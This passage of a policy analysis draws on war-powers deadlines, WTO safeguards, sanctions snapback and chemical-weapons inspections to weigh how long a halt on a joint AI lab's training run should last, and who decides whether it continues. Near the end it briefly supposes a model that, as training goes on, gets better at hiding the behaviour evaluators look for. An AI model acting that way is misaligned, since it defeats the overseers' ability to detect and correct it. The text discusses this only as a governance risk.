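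Other critics disputed the facts in Trump's letter. During the American Civil War, the Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war, and the Justice Department has taken the same view since. The shots of 19 April also contradicted the claim that nobody had exchanged fire, unless an exchange requires both sides to shoot. The law also covers imminent hostilities, not only actual ones. Hegseth had said that US forces could resume attacks "at the push of a button", and more than 50,000 troops were still in the region.

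The critics have the stronger legal argument, especially on imminence, but it made no practical difference in May because nobody with authority over the president had to rule on it.

### A second 60 days

Three days after the letter, the US Navy began escorting merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz under the name Project Freedom. Iranian forces attacked, and the Americans destroyed six Iranian speedboats. Hegseth called the mission "separate and distinct" from Epic Fury, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the fighting was below the threshold of major combat. US forces struck Iran again on 10 and 11 June, according to The Standing's *U.S. resumes Iran strikes for a second straight day* (2026). On 17 June, the two governments signed a memorandum meant to make the ceasefire permanent.

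By then the House had passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw from hostilities, by 215 to 208, and on 23 June the Senate adopted it by 50 to 48. It was the first time both chambers had passed such an order under the 1973 law (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). A White House official responded that the vote had no legal force, that it had succeeded only because two Republicans were absent, and that there were no hostilities left to end. The next day, after a heated meeting with Trump, the Senate rejected a joint resolution that could have become binding law. Two Republicans had changed their votes, saying they wanted to leave room for the negotiations.

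On 7 July, after Iran struck commercial ships, the United States launched new attacks. Trump sent Congress a second notice dated 10 July, the day he announced the ceasefire was "OVER", according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). He then reimposed the blockade. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reports that the notice opened another 60-day period. Under Hegseth's "pause" reading, the original period would have run out at the end of July. By treating the July fighting as a new war, the administration gained more than five weeks.

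The watchdog group POGO, in *The War Clock Never Stopped*, objected that both sides had kept attacking each other throughout May and early June, and that strikes resumed only nine days after the memorandum. It also found that the administration had measured the conflict differently when that was useful. A State Department memo from April described the conflict between the United States and Iran as "ongoing" since at least June 2025, despite months of relative quiet. The Pentagon recorded four deaths and more than 200 injuries after 7 July under "overseas operations" rather than Epic Fury.

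The second 60 days ended around 8 September without an authorisation from Congress, and the war continued. Opponents kept forcing votes. *Thượng viện Mỹ bác nghị quyết chấm dứt chiến dịch Iran*, on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, and Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* report the later tallies.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Type of resolution | For–against | Result | Source |
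|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | Concurrent | 213–214 | Failed | Anderson |
| 30 April | Senate | Joint | 47–50 | Failed | Anderson |
| Early June | House | Concurrent (no. 86) | 215–208 | Passed | The Standing |
| 23 June | Senate | Concurrent (no. 86) | 50–48 | Passed | Zengerle |
| 23 July | House | Concurrent (no. 89) | 214–208 | Passed | Báo Mới |
| 15 September | House | Concurrent (no. 93) | 220–204 | Passed | Outlook India |
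| 24 September | Senate | Concurrent (no. 89) | 49–50 | Failed | Báo Mới |
| 19 November | Senate | Concurrent (no. 93) | 48–51 | Failed | Outlook India |

The November vote came after midterm elections in which Trump's party lost heavily and the war was among voters' main complaints. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the September resolution, still voted no. He told CBS News that a resolution that does not go to the president is "just a statement from Congress" and that he had already made that statement (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

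Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 House seats from January 2027, enough to pass a joint resolution if they vote together. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and with every member voting they would be 11 votes short in the Senate and 32 short in the House. Congress might also go to court. Gregory Meeks, who sponsored the June resolution, introduced a measure in July that would make the House sue the president, but in September campaigners were still urging Congress to act, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*.

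### Whether the deadline still changes behaviour

Anderson thinks the law still has force. He describes a pattern of "conspicuous compliance", in which presidents stretch the law's wording but also adjust their operations so that they can claim to obey it. They have reason to do this, since open defiance makes a court more likely to intervene and a long war needs money from Congress. The missed deadline also gives members of the president's own party a reason to oppose him without condemning the war.

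Trump's conduct on 1 May fits this description. He told reporters that every other president had considered the law "totally unconstitutional" and that he agreed, yet in his letter he claimed to have met the deadline. He also conceded that hostilities had begun on 28 February, which presidents usually avoid admitting and which could hurt the government in court. Officials also chose their words with the law in mind. L.A. Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026) traces how they replaced "war" with terms such as "conflict" and "military operation", and links the 5 May announcement that Epic Fury was over to the 60-day limit.

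There is good evidence that the deadline changed some votes. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, switched sides on 30 April and gave as her reason that the administration was about to exceed the limit. Senator Lisa Murkowski drafted an authorisation with measures of success and exit criteria, and Tom Barrett proposed one in the House that would have ended combat operations before August. Senate leaders refused to fast-track Murkowski's text because the law reserves that procedure for authorisations introduced at least 30 days before the deadline, so members who had waited to see how the war was going were too late to use it.

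Evidence that the deadline changed the fighting is much weaker. Trump ordered the ceasefire more than three weeks before 1 May, and he suspended Project Freedom on 6 May, reportedly because foreign diplomats asked him to. When Iran attacked ships in July, he resumed the bombing and sent Congress a new notice. Nothing in the public record establishes that the administration would have fought harder in May and June without the law, though it might have.

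The evidence from older operations is also inconclusive. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* draws on a New York University review of all unclassified 48-hour reports. Nearly 40 of the reports concerned hostilities that presidents had justified as protecting or rescuing people or responding to threats. Thirty of those operations ended within one or two days, so few came near the 60-day limit. Presidents may keep operations short because of the deadline, but an embassy evacuation would be short without one.

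The law reliably produces a public justification for military action. Presidents usually send the required reports, and critics can compare them with events, as they did with the claim that nobody had fired since 7 April. That made it somewhat harder politically to continue, but it did not make the president stop.

### Why a joint lab could do better, and where it could not

A president can get around the limit largely because he commands the forces it applies to. He decides when to report, what counts as hostilities, when they have ended and whether to withdraw. A member of a joint lab would usually have far less control. In the Dutch example, the lab's own operators restart the run, and the Netherlands controls no chips that it could keep idle.

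The start of a training halt should be easy to establish, because a lab's computers log the minute at which training stops and every member could read the log. The 1973 law counts from the date on which a report was due, so a president cannot gain time by reporting late, but somebody still has to establish that date. Congress once did so itself, in a 1983 resolution on Lebanon, according to Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*.

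"Training" could be interpreted as flexibly as "hostilities". A majority that disliked the halt might continue to adjust the model's parameters and call it testing. A member that triggered a halt might, once it lapsed, demand a safety inspection that occupied all the chips and so keep training stopped. Agreeing on definitions beforehand would help with both problems, provided that the member who benefits from a narrow reading does not also decide which reading applies.

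Counting calendar days without interruption would prevent a member from pausing the clock, but the member could still lift a halt on day 29, announce on day 33 that the danger had returned, and claim another 30 days. Trump did essentially this in July. Whether it works depends on who decides if the second emergency is new.

The hardest problem is enforcing the expiry against a state that hosts the data centres. If the United States called a halt and refused to let it lapse, a ruling that the halt had expired would have about as much effect as the Senate's vote of 23 June. The United States could keep the data centres on its own soil switched off whatever the charter required, and under MacAskill's plan those would be half of the total.

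American reformers have drawn a similar lesson and want consequences that need no further vote. Two bills introduced during Biden's presidency would shorten the limit to 20 days, define "hostilities" and automatically cut off money for operations that break the rules. Just Security notes that officials who spent money anyway would violate a separate law against spending beyond what Congress has provided. There is a precedent, since Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973 by prohibiting funds for it.

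A joint lab could likewise make a host state's share of the chips or licence income depend on restarting the run on time. The partners could also keep a copy of each checkpoint in another member's data centre, but that would help only if it had enough chips to continue the run.

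## What do the WTO's 200-day provisional safeguards show?

World Trade Organization rules provide for an emergency measure whose continuation depends on an investigation instead of a vote. A safeguard is a temporary tariff or import limit that a government may impose when a surge in imports seriously injures the domestic companies that make the same product, or threatens to. The exporters need not have done anything unfair. When the government can't wait for the full investigation, it may impose a provisional safeguard and investigate while the measure is in force.

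A joint lab would need something similar, since its members would mostly want to know whether the test result that alarmed one of them was real.

### What Article 6 requires

The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* normally makes a government investigate before it acts. National authorities must announce the investigation, hear importers, exporters and other interested parties, and publish their reasoning. They need objective evidence that imports caused the injury, and a threatened injury must be "clearly imminent". Article 6 allows a provisional safeguard before all this is finished, on these conditions:

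- The circumstances are critical, meaning that delay would cause damage that would be difficult to repair.
- The authorities have made a preliminary finding of clear evidence that increased imports have caused serious injury or threaten to.
- The measure lasts no more than 200 days.
- It should take the form of a higher tariff, which the government promptly refunds if the full investigation does not confirm the injury.
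- The days it runs count towards the maximum duration of the safeguard as a whole.

The government must notify the WTO's Committee on Safeguards, which any member can join, before the measure takes effect. It must begin consulting other members immediately after the measure takes effect, but it doesn't need their consent.

The first condition, that waiting would do lasting harm, would transfer well to a training halt. The requirement for clear evidence would be harder to meet. On day 0 of the earlier example, the Netherlands had only a few alarming test logs. A charter that required clear evidence would exclude many early alarms as grounds for a halt, including some that later proved correct.

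The strictness of the requirement also depends on who applies it. Bahamas Trade Info's *Egypt launches safeguard investigation on cold rolled coil* (2025) reports that Egypt notified the WTO on 10 September 2025 that it had opened an investigation into imports of certain steel products that day and had imposed a provisional measure. Egypt's authorities had evidently reached their preliminary finding by the time they announced the investigation.

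### The waiting period in Article 7

If the investigation supports the measure, the government can replace it with a definitive safeguard. The provisional days count toward the limit of four years, or eight with an extension, so a government that has used all 200 has about three years and five months left of the first four years. If a safeguard lasts more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals, and if it lasts more than three years, the government must also review it by the midpoint.

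Article 7 also requires a government to wait before applying another safeguard to the same product. The wait must be at least as long as the first safeguard lasted, and no less than two years. Developing countries wait half as long, with the same two-year minimum.

A milder rule applies to safeguards of 180 days or less. The government may apply a new one a year after it introduced the first, provided it has not used safeguards on that product more than twice in the preceding five years. A provisional tariff that runs its full 200 days is 20 days too long to qualify. The text leaves some doubt about whether a provisional tariff that is never confirmed starts the ordinary waiting period, because Article 6 counts provisional days towards the four- and eight-year limits but does not mention the waiting period.

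The waiting period has no exception for a new surge in imports, apart from the milder rule for short measures. It therefore works like the broader of the two bans on repeat halts in the Dutch example and has the same drawback, although an industry can usually survive the delay.

The waiting period also binds only the country that applied the safeguard. *Safeguards*, part of a report by Japan's trade ministry (METI), describes how the European Union, Canada, Turkey and the Eurasian Economic Union opened steel investigations one after another in response to American steel tariffs. Each could do so without breaking the waiting rule. In a joint lab, such a rule would stop the Netherlands from calling a second halt on day 31 but would leave Germany free to call one.

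### India's steel duty, from March to December 2025

India used Article 6 for flat steel in 2025. On 18 March the commerce ministry's investigating authority, the Directorate General of Trade Remedies (DGTR), reported a sudden and sharp rise in imports and critical circumstances, and recommended a provisional duty of 12%, according to the Indian tax site TaxTMI. The finance ministry, which makes the final decision in such cases, imposed the duty on 21 April for 200 days on five categories of steel, including hot-rolled coils and plates, according to The Week's *Govt imposes 12 pc safeguard duty on certain steel products* (2025).

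The DGTR issued its final findings on 16 August, the 118th day of the duty. It concluded that the threat to Indian steelmakers remained serious and recommended a three-year duty. The steelmakers' association, which had pushed for the measure, welcomed the recommendation, while companies that buy steel feared higher costs (Outlook Business' *India Inc torn over DGTR's recommendation for steel safeguard duty*).

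The finance ministry did not act on the findings until 30 December, almost eight weeks after the provisional duty reached its 200-day limit on 6 November. The definitive duty is 12% in the first year, 11.5% in the second and 11% in the third, according to Lokmat Times' *India imposes up to 12% safeguard duty*. The ministry dated the first year from 21 April 2025, so the provisional days count towards the total, as Article 6 requires. That first year also includes the weeks between 6 November and 30 December, and it is unclear whether importers owed duty on steel that arrived then.

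The investigation finished with 82 days to spare, but the decision based on it still came late. A joint lab could make the same mistake if its charter set a deadline for investigators but none for members to act on their report.

The provisional duty may have achieved much of its purpose before it was confirmed. BigMint's *India imposes three-year safeguard duty on flat steel imports* (2025) reports that imports from China fell by more than half between April and November 2025. The duty was in force for most of those months, though other causes may have contributed to the fall.

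Japan, by contrast, never made its only Article 6 measure definitive. In April 2001 it imposed extra tariffs of between 106% and 266% on imports of onions, shiitake mushrooms and tatami matting above a set quantity. The tariffs protected growers for 200 days. METI records that Japan has never adopted a definitive safeguard under the agreement.

### How often do investigations support the measure?

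There seems to be no published count of how many provisional safeguards governments have imposed or how many became definitive. The WTO's *Safeguard Measures* dataset counts the investigations members open and the measures they adopt, but it has no separate series for provisional measures. Someone could probably build a partial count from the World Bank's *Temporary Trade Barriers Database* (2021), which draws on notifications and case documents from 30 countries.

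The figures for safeguards in general are still informative. METI's table, compiled from WTO notifications, covers the years from 1995 to 2018.

| Member | Investigations opened | Definitive safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| India | 43 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 29 | 18 |
| United States | 12 | 8 |
| Canada | 4 | 0 |
| Australia | 4 | 0 |
| All members | 347 | 173 |

About half of all investigations led to a definitive safeguard, so national authorities do not simply approve whatever their industries request. The other half were not all rejections, since some of the 2018 investigations were probably still open at the end of that year, and governments can drop a case for diplomatic reasons. Investigations with provisional safeguards could lead to definitive ones more often, because governments impose provisional safeguards where the early evidence looks strong.

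Judges outside the importing country have repeatedly rejected safeguards that national authorities had approved. Lissel (2021), in *Safeguard Measures*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, reports that no safeguard had yet been found to comply with WTO rules. Exporting countries probably challenge the weakest ones, so this doesn't mean that every safeguard was unjustified. Lissel also thinks that the WTO's dispute bodies have interpreted the agreement as favouring free trade more than its text does.

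Outside review has since weakened because a block on appointments has disrupted the WTO's appeal system. Meanwhile, governments are using safeguards more. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) reports that members opened 4 investigations in 2022 and 14 in 2025, and had already opened 21 by June 2026. The record is 34, set in 2002. The post suggests that Chinese exports may be part of the reason but finds no clear pattern in the products.

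### The state that acts also confirms

Under the Italian and American rules, a legislature was supposed to decide whether the executive's measure continued, but under Article 6 the importing state itself imposes the tariff, investigates whether it was justified and then confirms it. In India, the same directorate made both findings and the same ministry made both decisions.

Other WTO members can comment on a safeguard, but they do not vote on whether it should continue. If an affected member asks, the Committee on Safeguards can examine whether a government followed the required procedure. The committee met in April 2026 and will next meet in the week of 26 October, according to Freight News' *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products*. Because its meetings are about six months apart, it might discuss a provisional tariff only once before the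 tariff expires.

Exporting countries have more influence through retaliation. A government that applies a safeguard is supposed to offer them compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides can't agree within 30 days, the exporters may withdraw trade benefits of equal value. This gives the importing state a reason to be careful, even though it decides for itself whether the safeguard is justified.

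That pressure can also lead governments to act outside the rules. METI says that from the 1970s importing countries increasingly asked exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily", partly because the conditions for a lawful safeguard were unclear and compensation was politically difficult. The 1994 agreement banned such arrangements. In return, it made safeguards easier to use by barring retaliation for the first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules.

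A joint lab could face the same problem. If a formal halt is too expensive, a worried member may delay the run informally, for example by recalling its staff or holding up a data centre permit. The other members would then have no end date to rely on.

Self-confirmation is poorly suited to a training halt because a halt stops the run for every member, whereas a country's tariff applies at its own border and leaves its trading partners free to sell to one another. If the Dutch authorities could confirm a halt they had imposed themselves, the Netherlands could veto the project without any outside check. The lab's engineers would not be neutral either, since they have an interest in restarting. Investigators whom neither side controls could publish their findings before the members vote, which would combine the WTO's requirement for evidence with confirmation by a larger body.

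### Why a refund would work differently for a halt

The refund in Article 6 makes an unjustified tariff partly reversible. Importers get back the duty they paid, but exporters do not recover lost orders, and a factory that bought more expensive domestic steel to avoid the duty gets nothing. An importer who passed the cost on to customers may keep the refund as profit.

A refund can't restore the time lost to a mistaken halt, but the charter could make the member that triggered it compensate the others if the investigation found no danger. This would resemble the WTO rule only superficially, because a government that refunds a tariff returns money it has collected and is no poorer than if it had never acted. A member that triggers a halt collects nothing, so any compensation would be a penalty.

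The penalty would also fall hardest on small members. The 30-day halt in the earlier example cost about $222 million, of which the Dutch share was about $4 million. If the Netherlands had to reimburse the other members, a false alarm would cost it more than fifty times that share. It would then trigger a halt only when nearly certain of the danger, so the power to halt on thin evidence would be of little use. Charging the triggering member a modest fixed sum might discourage obstruction without having this effect, though the WTO's experience does not indicate how large the sum should be.

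### A tariff that only Congress could extend

Section 122 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose an import surcharge of up to 15% for at most 150 days to deal with serious international payments problems. Only an act of Congress can extend the surcharge.

No president used Section 122 for half a century, according to Gibson Dunn's *Section 122 Global Tariffs Invalidated by the Court of International Trade*. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Donald Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. The same day, he invoked Section 122 to impose a 10% surcharge on most imports. The surcharge took effect on 24 February, so its 150 days would end on 24 July, as Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) explains.

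Twenty-four states and two importers sued before the deadline, and on 7 May the Court of International Trade held the surcharge unlawful. Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* reports that the government appealed the next day. Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026) reports that the trade court had declined to block the surcharge for everyone, and that the appeals court temporarily suspended the judgment even for the importers who had won. The government therefore kept collecting the surcharge.

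The deadline ended the surcharge, which the lawsuit had not done. The surcharge expired at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July without an extension from Congress, according to the customs broker Shapiro's *What Is Section 122*. But that same year, the same president twice let the 60-day limit on the Iran war pass without accepting that it bound him.

One reason is probably that the tariff deadline was harder to dispute. Trump's own proclamation fixed the first and last day, so officials could not argue about when the period began, as they did with "hostilities". Importers can also show a court exactly how much an unlawful tariff has cost them, while members of Congress struggle to show any personal injury from an unauthorised war.

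The deadline was also fairly easy to obey, because Trump could let the surcharge expire without giving up his trade policy. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) described the surcharge as a "bridge" to tariffs under other statutes, and by May the administration was already conducting investigations that could support new tariffs on up to 60 countries.

The kill switches in MacAskill's plan might also give a member of a joint lab a way to prolong a halt past its time limit. If one founder could use a switch alone, it could let a halt lapse on day 30 and shut down the data centre on day 31. The charter's time limit would therefore have to cover every power that can stop a training run, whatever the charter calls it.

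## Should silence end a halt or keep it in force?

On paper, the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution favours caution, because the fighting has to stop if Congress does nothing. The 30-day limit in the Dutch example has the opposite effect. If the founders do nothing, operators restart the training that one of them considered dangerous. A charter that copied the American rule word for word would therefore make the riskier outcome the default.

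The alternative is a halt that continues until members vote to end it. The choice matters whenever neither side can win a vote. In the Dutch example, the motion to extend failed, and a motion to restart would have failed too.

### Who has to win the vote

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007), a study of American laws with end dates, treats expiry as a default rule. Formally, a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. In practice the difference is large, because blocking a law is almost always easier than passing one, and an end date shifts the need for a majority from opponents seeking repeal to supporters seeking renewal. Opponents also have little reason to fight a law that will soon expire anyway.

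With nine founders and a six-vote requirement, any four can block a motion by voting no or staying away. If the halt lapses by default, four founders who want to restart the run can end the halt by blocking its renewal. If the halt persists by default, the Netherlands and three allies can keep the run stopped for as long as they agree.

Gersen argues for expiry mainly because a legislature that decides a second time knows at least as much as it did the first time. An end date therefore helps most when the first decision was likely to be wrong. He thinks this is common with new risks, which the public often overestimates. A temporary law lets a government respond at once and reconsider when the alarm has faded. But if the first decision was right, its supporters have to win the same argument twice, and the end date gives their opponents a chance to undo it.

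Other scholars doubt that legislators learn much from the second round. Kysar (2011) argues that end dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that her case is convincing for tax law but that she applies it too widely. Gersen himself describes a tax credit for hiring certain workers that Congress extended and then made permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring.

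An alarm about a training run fits Gersen's case for expiry better than most laws do, because a member calls the halt based on a few test logs and investigators can learn a lot more within weeks. A joint lab would still have to make sure its members received the findings before they voted.

### The argument for lapse

A lapse rule limits what a member can gain by obstruction, because the other members can just wait for the end date. If the halt stayed in force by default, they would need six votes to restart training. Elbridge Gerry made a similar argument about import duties in the first US Congress, warning that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block the law's repeal.

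If silence ends a halt, the member that called it also has to defend it to the others to keep it in force. Alexander Hamilton gave this reason for the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, which forces Congress to debate the army again and vote on it in public. If silence kept the halt in force, the Netherlands could answer every question about its evidence by asking for more time.

The states with the most to lose from delay, above all the United States, would probably refuse to join a lab in which any four founders could stop training indefinitely. A power to impose halts that lapse by default is more likely to get into the charter.

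### The argument for persistence

Gersen's theory deals mainly with how likely a decision is to be wrong, but for a training halt the size of the harm matters at least as much. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that restarting on day 31 would cause an accident that another 30 days of investigation would prevent. Those 30 days would cost about $222 million, so extending the halt is worthwhile if the accident would do more than about $22 billion of damage. Many of the accidents people fear from frontier AI would be far worse than that, and some would be irreversible.

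This calculation holds only if more investigation would prevent the accident, and members who forget that condition could use it to justify almost any halt. After two months of testing without a finding, another 30 days will rarely prevent anything. The calculation is therefore a good argument for extending a halt while an investigation is unfinished, but a poor one for leaving it in force indefinitely.

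Under a lapse rule, opponents can also end a halt by waiting, without answering the evidence or even attending the meeting. The lab's engineers hold most of the logs, and if they want to restart training, they have little reason to hand the logs over quickly. A halt that stayed in force by default would give them a reason, since training could not resume until they had satisfied enough members. But it would also remove the triggering member's reason to hurry, and that member might prefer an investigation that never finished.

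A simple default produces the same result whenever there is no majority, even though the reason matters. Restarting is reasonable if members studied the findings and remained unconvinced. But if they failed to meet, or the investigators were still working, the lack of a majority is no evidence that the run is safe.

### Thirty days in MIRI's draft treaty

The closest match to a 30-day halt in an AI proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². A technical body led by a Director-General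 would administer these limits, under an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China.

Article III lets the Director-General immediately change the limits on training, the size of the chip clusters under monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would endanger security. After thirty days, the change needs the Executive Council's approval to stay in force. Each council member has a veto, so an emergency change lapses unless the United States and China both approve it.

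For individual training runs, the draft has the opposite default, so runs stay stopped if nobody acts. A government that discovers a run above the limits must halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Even a permitted run above 10²² operations cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing.

The two defaults are compatible because a lapse has different effects in the two settings. When an emergency change lapses under MIRI's treaty, the old limit returns and still bans anything near the frontier, but when a halt lapses in a joint lab, the frontier run resumes. Article III is therefore weak support for letting a training halt lapse, even though its 30-day period matches the Dutch example.

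The draft's veto over extensions would also work badly in a joint lab. If each of nine founders could veto an extension, any one of them could end a halt when its first period ran out. The draft also gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and Scher and colleagues comment that the body's rapid decisions must survive that veto. If the veto applies during the 30 days, either government could cancel an emergency change on the day the Director-General made it. A joint lab's charter would have to protect the first period from any such veto.

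### How UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the governments most worried about Iranian cheating could not count on the Council to reimpose sanctions. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains that the negotiators therefore wrote an unusual clause, which became known as the snapback.

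The text of Resolution 2231, which the United Nations published in full, sets out the procedure:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notice.
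4. Unless it adopts the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The state that gave notice can stop the process by reporting that the issue has been resolved. Otherwise, a permanent member that wants sanctions back can restore them by vetoing the resolution that would continue the relief.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. They cited a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The Security Council held the required vote on 19 September, according to the United Nations' *Non-Proliferation* (2025). Four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A six-month extension of the deal, which China and Russia had drafted in August, failed by the same vote on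 26 September. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

The default probably decided the result. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. If the nine states that opposed further relief had instead proposed new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes. But China or Russia could have vetoed the resolution, and the sanctions would have stayed off even though all 15 governments held the same opinions.

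The side that the default favours also has less reason to wait for evidence. On 10 September the International Atomic Energy Agency announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections. The agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have verified before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out. The European governments were apparently not reassured, and they could let the 30 days run out without persuading anyone. Opponents of a training halt could do the same under a lapse rule.

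Galbraith expected the snapback to give its holders bargaining power while the deal was in force, and the Europeans tried to use it. They offered to extend the deal temporarily if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. By their account, Iran did not engage. Galbraith thought the low threshold for reimposing sanctions was justified in this case despite its drawbacks, but advised the Council to set higher thresholds in most other cases. A persistent halt would give similar power to any founder with three allies, and most of its targets would be partners who had broken no agreement.

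In a joint letter on 2 September, China, Iran and Russia argued that the notice was "null and void" because the Europeans had broken their own commitments and skipped required steps. If doing nothing keeps a measure in force, its opponents have a strong reason to claim that it never validly began. A joint lab could reduce such disputes with a rule that a signed notice with logs attached is enough to start a halt, whatever the other members think of the sender's motives.

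The snapback also lacks the immediate effect that makes a halt useful in an emergency. Sanctions relief continued throughout the 30 days and ended only when they were over. A training halt designed this way would let the run continue while members argued about it.

### Twelve hours to block a chemical weapons inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to cancel it. Any member state can request one at any site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to cancel the inspection, and needs a three-quarter majority of all its members to do so. The state that asked and the state under suspicion cannot vote. Preparations continue while the council deliberates.

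The council may cancel an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Finding the suspicion unlikely is not enough. It judges the request more fully after the inspection, when it reviews the inspectors' report and decides whether the requesting state abused its right to request one. If so, it considers whether that state should pay some of the costs.

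States appear never to have requested a challenge inspection, so there is little evidence of how well this works in practice. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Governments that have other ways to act will not necessarily use a procedure just because it is easy.

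The rule would suit the start of a training halt. Three quarters of nine founders rounds up to seven, so if the Netherlands could not vote on its own notice, seven of the other eight would have to agree that it was abusive. That threshold would stop a halt with no evidence behind it but protect one based on a few worrying logs. The twelve-hour limit is an advantage here because it leaves members too little time to investigate the logs and turn the check into an early vote on whether the danger is real.

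The same rule would be a poor way to decide whether a halt should continue. An inspection is a limited task that ends with a report, and it mainly burdens one state for a short time. If ending a halt required seven of eight founders to agree, any two could keep the burden on all eight for as long as they held out.

### Rules between lapse and persistence

A charter can let halts lapse by default and set separate rules for situations in which failure to reach a majority for renewal is poor evidence of safety.

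The snapback procedure guarantees a vote, so the Security Council can't avoid a decision by leaving it off the agenda. South Korea, as Council president in September 2025, introduced the required resolution itself and later scheduled the vote. A joint lab could likewise require its director to propose an extension by day 20 and hold the vote by day 26, even if no member asked. Opponents could still stay away, so their absence should not help them. If the charter counted only votes cast, the Dutch motion would have had five of the seven.

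If a vote is guaranteed on a fixed date, members may have to vote when investigators have only a partial answer. This is still better than letting the halt lapse without discussion, because each government has to state a position that its own public can hold against it if something goes wrong.

A short extension could help when members cannot vote, perhaps because a security failure has cut their communications or too few of them can attend. Parts of the Patriot Act, the main US law against terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire in late 2005. Gersen recounts that Congress renewed them for three months, then renewed most of them for longer in March 2006. The extra time led to a decision, but Congress had to vote for the short renewal first, so an extension for members who cannot vote would have to be automatic.

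If a joint lab cannot hold a vote on a halt, it cannot vote on extra time either, so the extension would have to be automatic. A seven-day extension would cost about $52 million. The charter should allow an extension only once per halt and only if no valid vote took place, since a failed vote is already a decision. But members who expected to lose could stay away to prevent a quorum and gain a week. A low quorum, or permission to vote remotely, would make that harder.

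The terms of an extension also need to be fixed in advance. Russia's first draft for extending the Iran deal would have barred the Security Council from any substantive consideration of the matter during the extra six months, preventing the Europeans from using the snapback. Russia and China later removed that clause. Members of a joint lab could try a similar bargain, accepting another week's halt in exchange for a promise that nobody would raise the same concern again.

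When a halt lapses, the training run can resume under restrictions. MIRI's draft allows inspectors to require changes to a run before approving it, and obliges the government responsible to provide checkpoints on request. After the failed Dutch motion, the lab could resume training but keep the model cut off from outside networks, give evaluators a checkpoint every week and bar staff from using the model for other work. If the extra testing slowed the run by a tenth, it would cost about $0.7 million a day, compared with $7.4 million a day for a full halt.

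Restrictions work best when the danger comes from what people allow the model to do. They are much weaker if training itself is the problem, for example because each week of it makes the model better at hiding the behaviour that evaluators are looking for. Restrictions can also affect whether a halt is renewed. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that the renewal of a temporary law depends on whether key legislators can accept the policy that returns when it expires. By the same reasoning, mild restrictions would make undecided members more willing to let a halt lapse, even when a full halt was still the right choice. The restrictions should therefore be demanding, and they need their own end date so that they don't become an easier way to obstruct.

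None of these rules is enough if investigators have confirmed the danger and four founders still block an extension. In that case, the charter could reverse the default and continue the halt until members voted to restart. Resolution 2231 offers a partial precedent, because the effect of Security Council inaction depended on what had come before it. When a commission of the deal's participants reviewed a proposed nuclear-related activity and recommended approval, the recommendation took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days. When a participant alleged a serious breach, sanctions returned unless the Council voted to continue the relief.

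In the Dutch example, investigators reproduced the behaviour in three of fifty attempts, but the lab's engineers blamed the test environment. This disputed result would not be enough to reverse the default. If independent investigators had ruled out the engineers' explanation by day 25, it would be reasonable to require six votes to restart training. This gives the investigators considerable power, and members would try to influence their selection, so the founders should agree on the investigators and the standard of proof before the first run begins.

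## How large should the confirming vote be, and should it rise with each extension?

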